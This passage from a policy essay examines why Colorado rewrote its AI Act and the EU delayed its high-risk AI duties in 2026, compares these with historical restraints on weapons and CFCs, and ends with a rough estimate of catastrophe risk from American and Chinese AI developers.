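Colorado's AI Act, by contrast, covered systems used in important decisions about people, such as hiring, and required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but spent the next two years urging legislators to revise it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). Legislators first delayed the law from February to June 2026. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement that takes effect in January 2027.

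Colorado's replacement law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and companies no longer have to assess their systems' likely effects. Companies must still tell people when automated tools materially influence an important decision. People affected by these decisions also keep some rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

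Colorado legislators had several reasons to retreat. Industry criticised the law, xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court, and Trump's December 2025 order threatened states with "onerous" AI laws. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes a general fear of overregulation and mentions the EU's decision to delay its rules. EU negotiators agreed to that delay only in May 2026, when Colorado's rewrite was nearly finished, so the agreement can't have mattered much. But the European Commission had proposed a delay the previous November, which may have encouraged people who thought Colorado was too far ahead of everyone else.

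Colorado backed down on its AI law before any court had ruled against it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the federal attempts to override state AI laws was a statute. Federal pressure may still have worked, since a state has to pay to defend its laws and companies dislike uncertainty. But the governor had wanted changes to the law since 2024, so it was vulnerable before Trump took office.

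The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, which include software for recruitment, credit checks and medical devices. Most stand-alone systems now have until December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and systems built into regulated products have until August 2028, a year later. The second recital of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

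The European Commission gave competition a more prominent place in its explanation. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) begins with a promise to strengthen European competitiveness, then turns to the missing standards and authorities. The Commission estimates that the changes could save between €297 million and €433 million. It did not carry out a full impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no real options to compare. Without that assessment, it is difficult to judge how much the delay itself would help European companies.

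The practical reason was probably genuine, because a company can't easily prove that it meets a requirement before the standard for it is finished. The EU also kept its rules for general-purpose models on schedule and gave the AI Office stronger powers, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those rules are the most relevant to frontier competition, so legislators would more likely have relaxed them first if they had acted mainly because they feared losing a race to build the best models.

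The new dates may not hold. The Commission wanted the start of the duties to depend on the availability of standards, but legislators chose fixed dates, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that Brussels only gained time. Companies that obtained one delay have good reason to ask for another if the standards are late again.

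### Which restraints survive?

Restrictions on biological weapons, spray cans and supersonic airliners lasted partly because these things had little military value. Nuclear tests mattered much more to the armed forces in 1961 than in 1992, when the United States had already carried out a thousand tests and the Cold War was over. But low military value mainly protects a rule from opposition by the military. Colorado's hiring rules had no military importance, and businesses still got them rewritten.

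Putting a restraint in a statute gives its supporters time to organise, but it can't protect a rule that the people in power have turned against. Trump could cancel Biden's order with a signature on his first day, much as Reagan revived the B-1 bomber that Carter had cancelled. Opponents of Colorado's law needed two years and a majority in the legislature, and some of the law survived. The EU delayed its rules about eight months after the delay was proposed. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was also an executive decision, but no later president reversed it, because none wanted the weapons.

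Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk duties were also vulnerable because companies hadn't yet paid to comply with them. A delay saved companies money and took away no protection that people already had. The EU's rules for general-purpose models had already applied for a year when the high-risk duties were postponed, and they stayed in force. A long wait doesn't always stop a law from taking effect. Britain gave pig farmers eight years and still banned sow stalls on time. But advocates can reduce the risk by asking for simple duties that start soon, as California did with SB 53.

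Support from domestic companies mattered most for CFCs. Large AI developers could give similar support if they already have to publish safety plans in California and New York and want their rivals to do so everywhere. The requirement would reach American rivals first, since Chinese companies are harder to reach.

Treaties followed several of these restraints, but they don't explain why the restraints lasted. The United States gave up biological weapons more than five years before the convention took effect. It has not conducted a nuclear test explosion since 1992, although the comprehensive test ban has never come into force. A treaty may have more effect on the rival's behavior, but only if someone can detect cheating. That was possible under the 1963 test ban but not under the biological weapons convention.

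The AI cases are only a few years old, so Colorado or Washington could adopt stricter rules again. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November 2026. A new government can restore a restraint as easily as end one, especially if most voters want the restraint.

The value of a lasting law depends on its purpose. Colorado's original rules could have protected job applicants there even if no other state had copied them. An American limit on dangerous AI training would protect Americans only partly, because an uncontrolled AI built in China could also harm them. Suppose American developers as a group have a 2 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe, and Chinese developers independently have the same chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then just under 4 percent. If an American rule halves the risk from American developers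 and China changes nothing, the total falls to about 3 percent, a reduction of about a quarter, however long the rule stays in force. The reduction would be smaller if the rule led Chinese developers to take more risks in order to overtake American ones.
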